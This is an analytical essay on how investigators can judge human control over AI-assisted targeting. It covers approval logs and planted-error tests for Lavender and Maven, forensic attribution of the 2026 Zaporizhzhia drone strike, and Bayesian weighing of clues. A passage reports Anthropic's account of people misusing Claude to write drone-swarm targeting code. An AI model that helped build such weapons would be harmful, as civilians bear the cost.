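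Suppose the officer refused none of the 120 proposals that shift. If 2 per cent of the software's proposals are wrong, the chance that a batch of 120 contains no wrong ones is 0.98^120, or about 9 per cent, so a perfect reviewer would refuse nothing on about one shift in eleven. If 5 per cent are wrong, the chance falls to 0.2 per cent, and a shift with no refusals becomes very suspicious.

The refusal rate therefore means little until somebody has estimated the software's error rate. To estimate it, the investigator can ask experienced analysts to recheck a sample of approved targets, using sources the software did not use. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, considers such checks more important than whether a human or a machine makes the decision. He told Newsweek that you can't say whether the tools are making things better or worse "if you don't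 assess the effects" (O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*).

High refusal rates are also ambiguous. An officer may refuse a third of the proposals because the unit has run out of bombs, so the reasons for refusal matter. Rejecting a machine's output can also be a mistake. In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected that output under extreme stress.

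The most direct test is an exercise with planted errors. The unit mixes 20 proposals known to be wrong into 200, using the same software but with no weapons attached, and counts how many the officer catches. An officer who catches 18 is plainly checking the proposals, unlike one who catches two. People tend to be more careful when they know they are being tested, so a good score is weaker evidence than a bad one.

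### Lavender and the 20 seconds

In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a program that rated how likely individuals in Gaza were to be militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each proposed target and handled dozens a day. The main check was that the target was a man. The outlets also reported that the army had tested a sample of Lavender's results and found about 90 per cent of them correct.

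The Israeli army denied using an AI system to identify terrorists. It said its information systems were only tools for analysts, who had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues also think the reports of decisions made within seconds were probably wrong. They cite later Washington Post reporting and attribute the use of Lavender to the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept.

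These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Commanders could have set the confidence level while some officers spent 20 seconds on each name. The existence of a rule requiring independent examination does not show that anybody followed it. One officer's estimate cannot establish how a whole army worked, but the approval logs could if they record how long each file was open and what else the officer consulted.

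If the officer's account is accurate, what the officer checked was a bigger problem than how long the check took. Checking that a target is a man can catch a woman listed by mistake, but not a male civilian. If 10 per cent of proposed targets were wrong, about 100 in every 1,000 would be errors, and nearly all the men among them would pass even if the officer spent ten minutes confirming that each was male.

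### Approval practice in the 2026 Iran war

The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* calls this a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. The total passed 13,000 within 38 days, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that Maven also proposed which unit should attack and with what munitions. A single approval may therefore have covered several decisions.

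A thousand strikes in a day is one every 86 seconds, but each target could have had a longer review if many people were reviewing targets at the same time. In one 12-hour shift, 42 people could spend half an hour on each target. The published accounts don't make clear whether Central Command, which ran the campaign, had that many reviewers. Kahn and colleagues note that before the war, an Army corps using Maven needed only 20 people to match a targeting cell that had relied on more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. Central Command's civilian-harm team has shrunk from ten people to one, according to *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026).

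The fullest description of the approval process comes from former officials. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that Central Command keeps a target list compiled over decades and scrutinised by military lawyers. Reviewers then check each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. This is the normal process, which may not have been followed under the pressure of the first day. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot", but also that AI could cut processes from hours or days to seconds (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told Newsweek that operators had exceedingly little time for review. None of these accounts states how long each approval took or how often reviewers refused one.

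On the first day, a missile hit a girls' school in the city of Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children, by O'Connor's figures. The Pentagon has not released its findings, so the details come from press reports about its inquiry. American databases still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarises Bloomberg's reporting. Commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main military database, according to the Chinese broadcaster CCTV, citing American reports. Some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence. Palantir, which makes Maven, said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it.

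David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, believes that a human made the final decision in the Minab strike (EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026)). He is probably right, but an approval log would confirm only that somebody gave the order. A timing test might not have exposed the mistake, because a conscientious reviewer with an hour and the same database would probably have approved the target too. The information test would have exposed it by showing that nobody had compared the database entry with a recent image or with the analyst's note.

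Commentators disagree about whether to blame the software. Albergotti blames the people who compiled the list and thinks AI would have been unlikely to make this error. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI sped up the use of faulty intelligence in decisions and left fewer opportunities to verify it. Lawfare emphasizes the loss of earlier safeguards, including about 166 staff who worked to reduce civilian harm. These explanations are compatible, since an old error does more damage when more strikes rely on the database and fewer people check for mistakes.

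Since the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven, which can now flag inconsistencies in the intelligence. The interface is therefore different today, so the investigator should ask for the version installed on 28 February.

### Could a minimum time or refusal rate be a legal limit?

The United States argued in 2018 that no fixed level of human judgement suits every situation, and that new technology would soon make any codified standard obsolete. According to Reaching Critical Will, Israel says it is impossible to define a level of human interaction below which a weapon would be unlawful in itself. In March 2026 the American delegation again refused the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*.

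Others want to specify what people must be able to do, without setting a number. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy (2024) would require that a person understand the context and have the cognitive and physical capacity to question the system's suggestions. Human Rights Watch (2025) points out that a kill switch means little if the operator has little time to use it, and wants people to exercise control at the time of the attack.

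The duty to do everything feasible to verify a target suggests that time matters, but it doesn't specify how much time is needed. The Diplomatic Insight's *How ‘Epic Fury’ Exposed International Humanitarian Law’s Fatal Gap* observes that lawyers have always judged feasibility by the time a human commander needs, and that no legal framework yet covers decisions made within seconds. But if an army could have waited an hour without losing the target, an hour of checking was feasible, however quickly the software proposed the target.

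A universal minimum review time would still be a poor rule. Three minutes is too long when a missile is incoming and may be far too short for a strike on an apartment block. An officer could also satisfy the rule by opening the file and waiting. A minimum refusal rate would be worse, because a unit could meet it by having the software add a few absurd proposals for officers to reject.

Such numbers would work better as triggers for questions. A treaty body or a national inspector could require an explanation whenever, say, an officer approved strikes near homes in under two minutes or refused none of 500 proposals. The state might have a good explanation, such as that other people had reviewed the strikes at length. The American objection about obsolete standards is weaker here, because inspectors could revise the triggers as the software changed.

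"Good faith" is a weak test, since an officer can approve targets by reflex while sincerely believing that the software is reliable. "Care" is easier to check because it depends on facts such as whether the officer opened the recent image. The UN group's May 2025 draft went further and asked states to "detect, correct or mitigate" automation bias as far as possible, as Kahn and colleagues note. A state would struggle to detect that bias without recording approval times and refusals or running exercises with planted errors, so even a government that rejects any legal minimum would need to collect most of this data.

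## Investigating a strike without the operator's cooperation

An investigator can time approvals and count refusals only if the operating state hands over its logs. If the state withholds them, or never admits to the strike, the investigator has to work from wreckage, radio recordings, witnesses' videos and whatever outsiders know about the weapon. The strike on Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 is the best public example. Unlike the reported attacks in Libya, it has a date, a place, named victims and a computer that somebody could examine.

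### The strike on Zaporizhzhia

The drone was a Molniya, a mass-produced Russian fixed-wing model. It approached the city in a group of about six, and Ukrainian air-defence officials say none transmitted radio signals. Operators had programmed it to fly to a specific filling station. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that it failed to clear an apartment building on the way, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. The explosion killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48.

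The first reports differed slightly. On the day of the strike, the head of the regional administration said that a drone had hit the grounds of the filling station and damaged cars there. The Ukrainian news site Holovne v Ukraini reported two dead and nine injured that evening. The statement about the grounds may have been imprecise, but with six drones in the air, a second one may have hit the station. An investigator would have to map every point of impact before deciding which wreck belonged to the drone that killed the three.

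Most public information about the wreckage comes from a New York Times report, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026). Ukrainian commanders first suspected autonomy because the drones that hit the city carried small Nvidia computers but had no antennas. A forensic team then examined debris from the fatal attack and from others. Officials said the computer from the fatal attack was not encrypted, so they could read the terrain images the drone used to navigate by landmarks and the code showing what kinds of object it had been trained to recognise and attack. The experts concluded that the drone had chosen its exact target itself, "most likely propane tanks".

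| Evidence | Who examined or observed it | What Kramer's report adds from outside the Ukrainian authorities |
|---|---|---|
| Wreck of the drone that killed the three | Ukrainian forensic team | No picture or outside examination |
| Two other wrecks that had not exploded | Ukrainian investigators | Reporters photographed the computers, and Nvidia identified them as its Jetson Orin module |
| Terrain images and target-recognition code | Ukrainian officials and drone experts | No copy or outside examination |
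| Radio silence | Ukrainian air defence | No recordings |

Meduza also noticed that the wreck of the fatal drone does not appear in the newspaper's article, so Nvidia's confirmation concerns two other drones. The confirmation makes the Ukrainian account of the fatal drone more believable, because it shows that drones of that kind existed and had reached the city. But nobody outside Ukraine has publicly confirmed what the fatal drone had on board.

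Almost all the evidence therefore comes from one side in the war. Ukraine wants to keep foreign chips out of Russian weapons and has good reason to present Russia as reckless. But its former defence minister told the same newspaper that Ukraine was testing self-targeting drones too. He is unlikely to have volunteered this if the aim had been to have such weapons condemned.

The Ukrainian account also predates the deaths, so nobody invented the autonomous Molniya to explain them. *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* (Zakharchenko, 2026) reports that on 3 July Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises the defence minister, warned that Russia had begun using an autonomous Molniya in Zaporizhzhia on a large scale. He added that drone detectors no longer offered protection, the Ukrainian site DSnews reported. But the warning also meant that the forensic team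 expected to find an autonomous Molniya, and the same kind of expectation led the analysts in Kabul to mistake water containers in a car for explosives.

By late August Russian authorities had not publicly acknowledged the strike, according to Gizmodo's *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians*. Many outlets have repeated the Ukrainian findings, but this does not independently confirm them. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) summarises the newspaper's report. *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident database, calls the strike one of the first "confirmed" cases of its kind, but software wrote the entry from press coverage. Gizmodo's version also drops the uncertainty in Kramer's "most likely propane tanks", saying the drone was "initially targeting propane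 tanks". An investigator should trace each claim back to the person who handled the physical evidence and count that person as one source, however many outlets repeat the claim.

### Clues in the wreckage, and their innocent explanations

Suppose that everything the Ukrainian officials described is accurate. Each clue could still have an explanation in which a person chose the target.

A drone without a radio antenna may be controlled through a cable. Both sides use drones that unreel an optical fibre behind them, which carries video to the pilot and commands back. Such a drone is remotely piloted but, like an autonomous one, sends no radio signals. Investigators can look for the drone's spool and for the fibre, which stays on the ground along its route. Six such drones would leave six fibres across the roofs of Zaporizhzhia. Investigators should also compare the distance to the nearest Russian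 positions with the longest fibre known to be in use.

An explosion can also destroy an antenna, which may be just a short piece of wire, so the two unexploded drones are better evidence about the design than the fatal one. If neither has an antenna or a socket for one, the builders probably never intended this type of drone to have a radio link.

Evidence of radio silence depends on what the receivers could detect. A drone can transmit on a frequency that nobody is monitoring, or through the mobile phone network, where its signal is hard to pick out among thousands of others. The air-defence officials would need to show which frequencies they were recording and whether the same receivers had picked up ordinary piloted drones that week. If they had, poor equipment would not easily explain the failure to detect signals from all six drones.

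A preset route is the hardest explanation to exclude. A Russian officer could have found the propane tank on a satellite photograph and entered its coordinates. The drone would then have needed no pilot, antenna or radio signal, even though a person chose the target. The terrain images also fit this explanation, because both sides jam satellite navigation and a drone on a preset route benefits from a camera and a map of landmarks. The missing antennas, radio silence and terrain images are therefore good evidence that nobody was flying the drone, but very weak evidence about whether a person or the drone's software chose the tank.

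The Nvidia module is also weak evidence of whether a person or software chose the target. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told Kramer that it was "the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. It shows that the drone had the computing power, but the same module can steer a drone to a target that a pilot has marked, which both armies were doing before the autonomous Molniya appeared. Ukrainian military intelligence reported on 12 August that it had found a Jetson Orin in a new Russian cruise missile, the S-71M Monokhrom, according to The Insider. People normally choose a cruise missile's target before launch, so the module there may only help it navigate.

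The remaining clue is the code, the only one that bears directly on who chose the target. Its value depends on which parts the experts read. A neural network consists largely of numbers, and nobody can read a list of targets from them. But the names of the categories it distinguishes, and the rules for what the drone does after recognising one, are often ordinary text.

The names of the object categories in a drone's recognition program can mislead if taken alone. Developers often start from a ready-made program, which may have been trained on a public collection of images. One widely used collection has 80 categories, including "person", "dog" and "toothbrush", so finding "person" on a drone's computer may mean only that nobody removed it. "Propane tank" isn't among the 80, so if it appears, somebody probably trained the program to find such tanks.

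Even so, the program might have used this ability only to correct its aim at a tank that an officer had selected. The mission file could show whether the choice was left to the software. If the file contains the position or picture of one tank, a person chose the tank, but if it contains only the station's position and the category, the software was meant to choose. Vadym Kushnikov of the Kharkiv Aviation Institute described the drone to Kramer as a preprogrammed tool trained "to track specific objects", which could describe either case.

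The investigator can also test the drone's software. The module is cheap, so a laboratory could load a copy of the software onto an identical module and run it on video of an approach to the filling station. If the software marks a tank that nobody designated and issues steering commands towards it, it could choose a target by itself. If it waits for an operator's mark, the Ukrainian interpretation is wrong. Testers should repeat the approach with the tank edited out, to see whether the software breaks off the attack, picks a pump or continues to fixed coordinates.

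The published account also leaves unclear whether the software had chosen a target, and if so, which one. The point of impact can't settle this because the drone hit a wall. If the program was still following landmarks when the building got in the way, the three people died because of a navigation error, a few seconds before the flight would have become autonomous targeting. A log on the module might show whether the software had already recognised a tank.

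### How the drones behaved

A drone's movements may show how it operated during a strike, whereas its wreckage shows only what it was capable of. Kallenborn suggests that suitable sensors could reveal an autonomous weapon by how quickly it reacts, because a computer can react faster than a person.

A person needs about a quarter of a second to react to something on a screen. If the video and the command together take another tenth of a second to travel, a piloted drone cannot begin to respond in less than about 0.35 seconds. That is about nine frames of a bystander's phone video recorded at 25 frames a second. If a van drives out from behind a wall and the drone starts to turn towards it three frames later, a pilot reacting to the van could not have ordered that turn.

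But a quick reaction shows only that software was steering, which could be terminal guidance following the van after a pilot had marked it. The drone might also have been about to turn anyway. A quick reaction suggests autonomous targeting only if the object had been out of sight until then, so nobody could have marked it, and if the same thing happens in several attacks.

Adaptation is more useful when the investigator can compare many strikes. Local air-defence officials told Kramer that the autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia had targeted pumps and propane tanks at filling stations, and military recruitment centres. On 9 July a drone hit another filling station in the city, killing one person and injuring three, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNN. People can choose filling stations as easily as software can, so the choice of target doesn't show which was responsible. But if a station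 had moved its tank across the yard the week before and a silent drone hit it in its new place, either somebody had a recent picture or the software recognised the tank, because an officer working from an old satellite photograph would have sent the drone to the tank's previous position.

When many drones strike at once, an investigator can estimate how many operators would have been needed to choose all the targets. Say 50 drones strike 50 separate targets within 60 seconds, and an operator needs 10 seconds to choose each target. Choosing all of them takes 50 × 10 = 500 seconds of attention. Each operator has only 60 seconds, and 500 ÷ 60 ≈ 8.3, so the attack needs at least nine operators. If the investigator can show that only two people were at the controls, software probably chose most of the targets.

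The result depends heavily on the assumptions. The attack needs three operators at 3 seconds per target and 25 at 30 seconds. More importantly, the calculation assumes that the operators cannot choose targets before that minute begins. With ten minutes to assign targets from a photograph before the drones arrive, one operator could choose all 50. The calculation is therefore most useful when the targets have just appeared, such as vehicles leaving a garage. It proves nothing about the six drones over Zaporizhzhia, because one operator could have handled them in a minute at the same rate.

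An outsider also rarely knows how many operators took part. Receivers on the ground can sometimes count control signals, and prisoners or intercepted conversations may reveal the size of a unit. Without such evidence, the investigator should report the minimum number of operators that human control would have required and leave open whether the unit had that many.

### The limits of drone forensics

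Kallenborn's essay draws on "Sherlock Drone", an article he wrote with Marcel Plichta for the RUSI Journal. A recovered drone may contain flight logs, altitude data, pictures and video, and specialists such as Conflict Armament Research can trace its parts. Whether investigators can interpret the data depends heavily on the type of drone. For a drone on general sale, they may have a reference copy of the original software to compare with the recovered one. They have no comparable reference for most military drones, which may also encrypt their memory or destroy themselves.

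Zaporizhzhia was therefore a lucky case that may not be repeated. The Russian developers can learn from press reports that the code was readable, and encrypting a small computer's storage is not difficult. An investigator who recovers the next Molniya may find the same airframe and module but no readable code, and would then lack the only clue that bears directly on the choice of target.

The drones that investigators recover intact are also a biased sample, because a drone that works explodes. An intact drone has failed in some way, and it may have carried an early version of the program or a test configuration. Investigators can learn from the two unexploded drones what the type looked like, but not whether the fatal one ran the same code.

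Careful handling can at least prevent some doubts about the evidence. The team should photograph the wreck where it lies, record the serial numbers of the module and its storage, and copy the memory before anyone switches the computer on, because starting it can alter files. It should then deposit a hash of the copy with somebody outside the country. It would still be worth doing this for the drone from the fatal strike in Zaporizhzhia.

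Kallenborn also considers evidence other than the wreck. Intercepted orders may mention autonomous attacks, and an army that uses autonomous weapons has to train people, write procedures and maintain equipment for them. This evidence usually shows that a state has a programme, not what happened in a particular strike, and states publish little of this information.

### Evidence from a developer's computer

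An unusual source of this kind appeared in September 2026, when Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on customers it had banned. The report describes six cases in which people used Claude to write software for conventional weapons, two of them Russian, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*.

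In one of the Russian cases, summarised in The Insider's *Anthropic says it disrupted a Russia-based operation* (2026), a group was developing a swarm of small attack drones under the names "DronDoc" and "Serafim". The onboard program could select targets, including from a category called "person", and order the detonation, all without a human. The developers had trained it on captured footage from Ukraine to distinguish friendly from enemy equipment. They repeatedly used the same coordinates in Donetsk Region as a demonstration target.

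This evidence has the advantage of not depending on Ukraine. It also shows intention more clearly than a wreck can, because Anthropic could see what the developers asked for. A design in which the software chooses a person and then triggers the warhead can't be dismissed as a leftover label, as the word "person" on a recovered computer could be. But outsiders have to rely on Anthropic's account, since only Anthropic has the logs, and a report about catching misuse also reflects well on its safeguards.

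The report cannot explain the strike of 6 July. Nothing in these accounts links the group to the Molniya. The group began working with Claude in mid-May, the month Ukraine says the autonomous test flights over Zaporizhzhia started, so somebody else had probably written that software already. Anthropic concluded that the group was a small freelance team and not directly part of the Russian state. Its members claimed funding from the Defence Ministry and Russia's Advanced Research Foundation, but Anthropic could not verify this. Eight of the group's nine accounts had been used only for ordinary freelance work.

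In another case from Anthropic's report, hackers that the company links to Russian espionage stole a manufacturer's complete development software for a drone vision system and spent several days taking it apart. They may have wanted to copy the system, defeat it or both. The two cases make it more believable that Russia would field a drone like the one Ukraine describes. An investigator can use them to estimate how likely autonomy was before examining the wreck, but can't count them as further evidence from the wreck.

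### Combining the clues

Several weak clues can together make a strong case. An investigator estimates the odds that software chose the target before considering the wreck, then multiplies them by a likelihood ratio for each clue. This ratio is how many times as often the clue turns up when software chose the target as when a person did. The numbers here are invented to illustrate the method.

Suppose one drone attack in ten on the city is autonomous, so the odds are 1:9. The lack of antennas and radio signals, taken together, gets a ratio of 4, the Nvidia module 2 and the target-recognition code 10:

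1/9 × 4 × 2 × 10 = 80/9

Odds of 80:9 are a probability of 80 ÷ 89, or about 90 per cent.

The investigator might trust the code less, because nobody outside Ukraine has read it or because it might only have corrected the aim at a tank that an officer had picked. If the code's ratio falls to 2, the odds are 16:9, or 64 per cent. If the memory is encrypted and there is no code to read, the odds are about even, at 8:9, or 47 per cent. A strong case therefore depends on having the code.

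The starting odds matter as much. If only one attack in a hundred is autonomous, the same three clues, with the code fully trusted, give a 45 per cent probability that the strike was autonomous. Beskrestnov's warning and the earlier wrecks are reasons to set higher starting odds for Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 than for elsewhere on the front. But an investigator who uses those wrecks to set the starting odds must not count them again as clues.

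Multiplying the ratios is valid only if each clue adds new information. Suppose that 80 of every 100 autonomous attacks involve drones without antennas, as do 20 of every 100 other attacks, in which the drones fly on fibres or preset routes. A missing antenna then has a ratio of 4. But a drone without an antenna cannot transmit, so all of these drones are also silent. Once the investigator knows that the antenna is missing, radio silence is equally common in both groups, and its ratio is 1. Giving it another ratio of 4 would wrongly raise the result from 90 to 97 per cent. The ratio for any further clue should compare how common it is in autonomous attacks and in other attacks, counting only those that already show the earlier clues.

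Clues can also depend on each other because the same people reported them. Suppose that, with all the evidence in, there is still a 10 per cent chance that the forensic team mixed up the wrecks or that somebody made up the findings. The probability is 90 per cent if the findings are sound, but returns to the original 10 per cent if they are not, so the overall figure is 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 10 = 82 per cent. While that doubt remains, further clues from the same team cannot raise the figure above 91 per cent. Having a second laboratory examine the memory would therefore help more than three new clues from the first team.

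Nobody has good figures for any of these ratios, so investigators should never present the result as a measurement in a finding. The calculation is still useful for identifying which piece of evidence the conclusion depends on, which here is clearly the code.

### Wording a graded finding

UN commissions of inquiry usually ask whether there are "reasonable grounds" to conclude that something happened. This standard requires enough reliable information for a sensible person to believe it did, but less than the proof beyond reasonable doubt needed for a criminal conviction. An inquiry can also grade the strength of its evidence. When the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons jointly investigated gas attacks in Syria, they classed the evidence for a finding as overwhelming, substantial or sufficient.

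It's better to split the finding into separate statements and grade each one, because a single grade for the whole strike would hide the differences between its parts. The table grades the statements about Zaporizhzhia this way, using the public evidence.

| Statement | Grade | What would raise it |
|---|---|---|
| A Russian drone attack killed three civilians near the filling station | Reasonable grounds, with strong evidence | A map of the impacts that ties one wreck to the deaths |
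| Nobody was piloting the drone when it crashed | Reasonable grounds | The radio recordings, and a search for fibre |
| The software could choose a tank that no person had designated | Credible, but from one side only | An outside test of the recovered program |
| People had chosen only the station and not a particular tank | Credible, but from one side only | The mission file |
| The software had chosen a target before the drone hit the wall | Undetermined | A log from the module |

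The finding might read: "There are reasonable grounds to conclude that nobody was piloting the drone when it crashed. Ukrainian investigators report that its software was designed to pick a propane tank at a station that people had chosen. Their account is credible, but no outside laboratory is known to have examined the program. The evidence does not show whether the software had picked a tank before the crash." Unlike the headline "AI drone kills three", this wording would still be accurate if investigators later found a mission file containing a tank's coordinates.

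The investigator should also state which standard of control the finding applies. If people chose the station and the software chose the tank, the drone fits the UN group's 2026 characterisation, unless the station as a whole counts as the specific target. The finding should also list the alternative explanations the investigator considered, such as fibre-optic control and preset coordinates, and the evidence for rejecting each. The phrase "consistent with autonomous targeting" is best avoided, because all the evidence about antennas and radio signals is equally consistent with an officer having chosen the coordinates from a map.

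### Who can investigate

No treaty body exists for autonomous weapons, so an institution with a broader mandate has to investigate. The obvious model is the UN Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine, which reached its findings about the drone attacks in Kherson without Russia's help. It was created by the Human Rights Council, where no state has a veto. The Security Council is much less promising. It set up the joint investigation in Syria in 2015, but Russia vetoed its renewal in 2017.

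The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions provides for an International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission to examine alleged violations of this kind. But the commission needs the consent of the states involved, and Russia withdrew its standing consent in 2019.

Ukrainian prosecutors can also open a case, and the International Criminal Court has jurisdiction over war crimes that Russian forces commit on Ukrainian territory. Castellanos-Jankiewicz doubts that a prosecution would succeed, because the court requires intent and the operators chose a category of target rather than a particular victim. This is a real difficulty if the charge concerns the three deaths, but less of one if the charge is attacking a civilian object, since on Ukraine's account a person deliberately sent an armed drone to a filling station in a city. The prosecutor would have to prove that the station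 was civilian and that the officer knew it, but perhaps not who or what chose the tank.

Private organisations have fewer powers but can often start sooner. Human Rights Watch investigated the drone attacks in Kherson, where the city council counted at least 30 civilians killed and 483 injured between 1 May and 16 December 2024. Such groups are good at finding witnesses and checking videos. They would need a technical partner to examine the contents of a module, as would journalists, who got to see two of the wrecks in Zaporizhzhia.

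All of these investigators need Ukraine's cooperation, because it has the module, but none needs Russia's. Ukraine may hesitate to share the module, because the terrain images and the code could reveal what its engineers have learned about countering the drone. It could limit that risk by giving copies of the memory to two laboratories in different countries that are not parties to the war, and asking them to publish only whether the copy matches the deposited hash, whether the mission file specifies a particular tank, and what the program does when it detects a tank.
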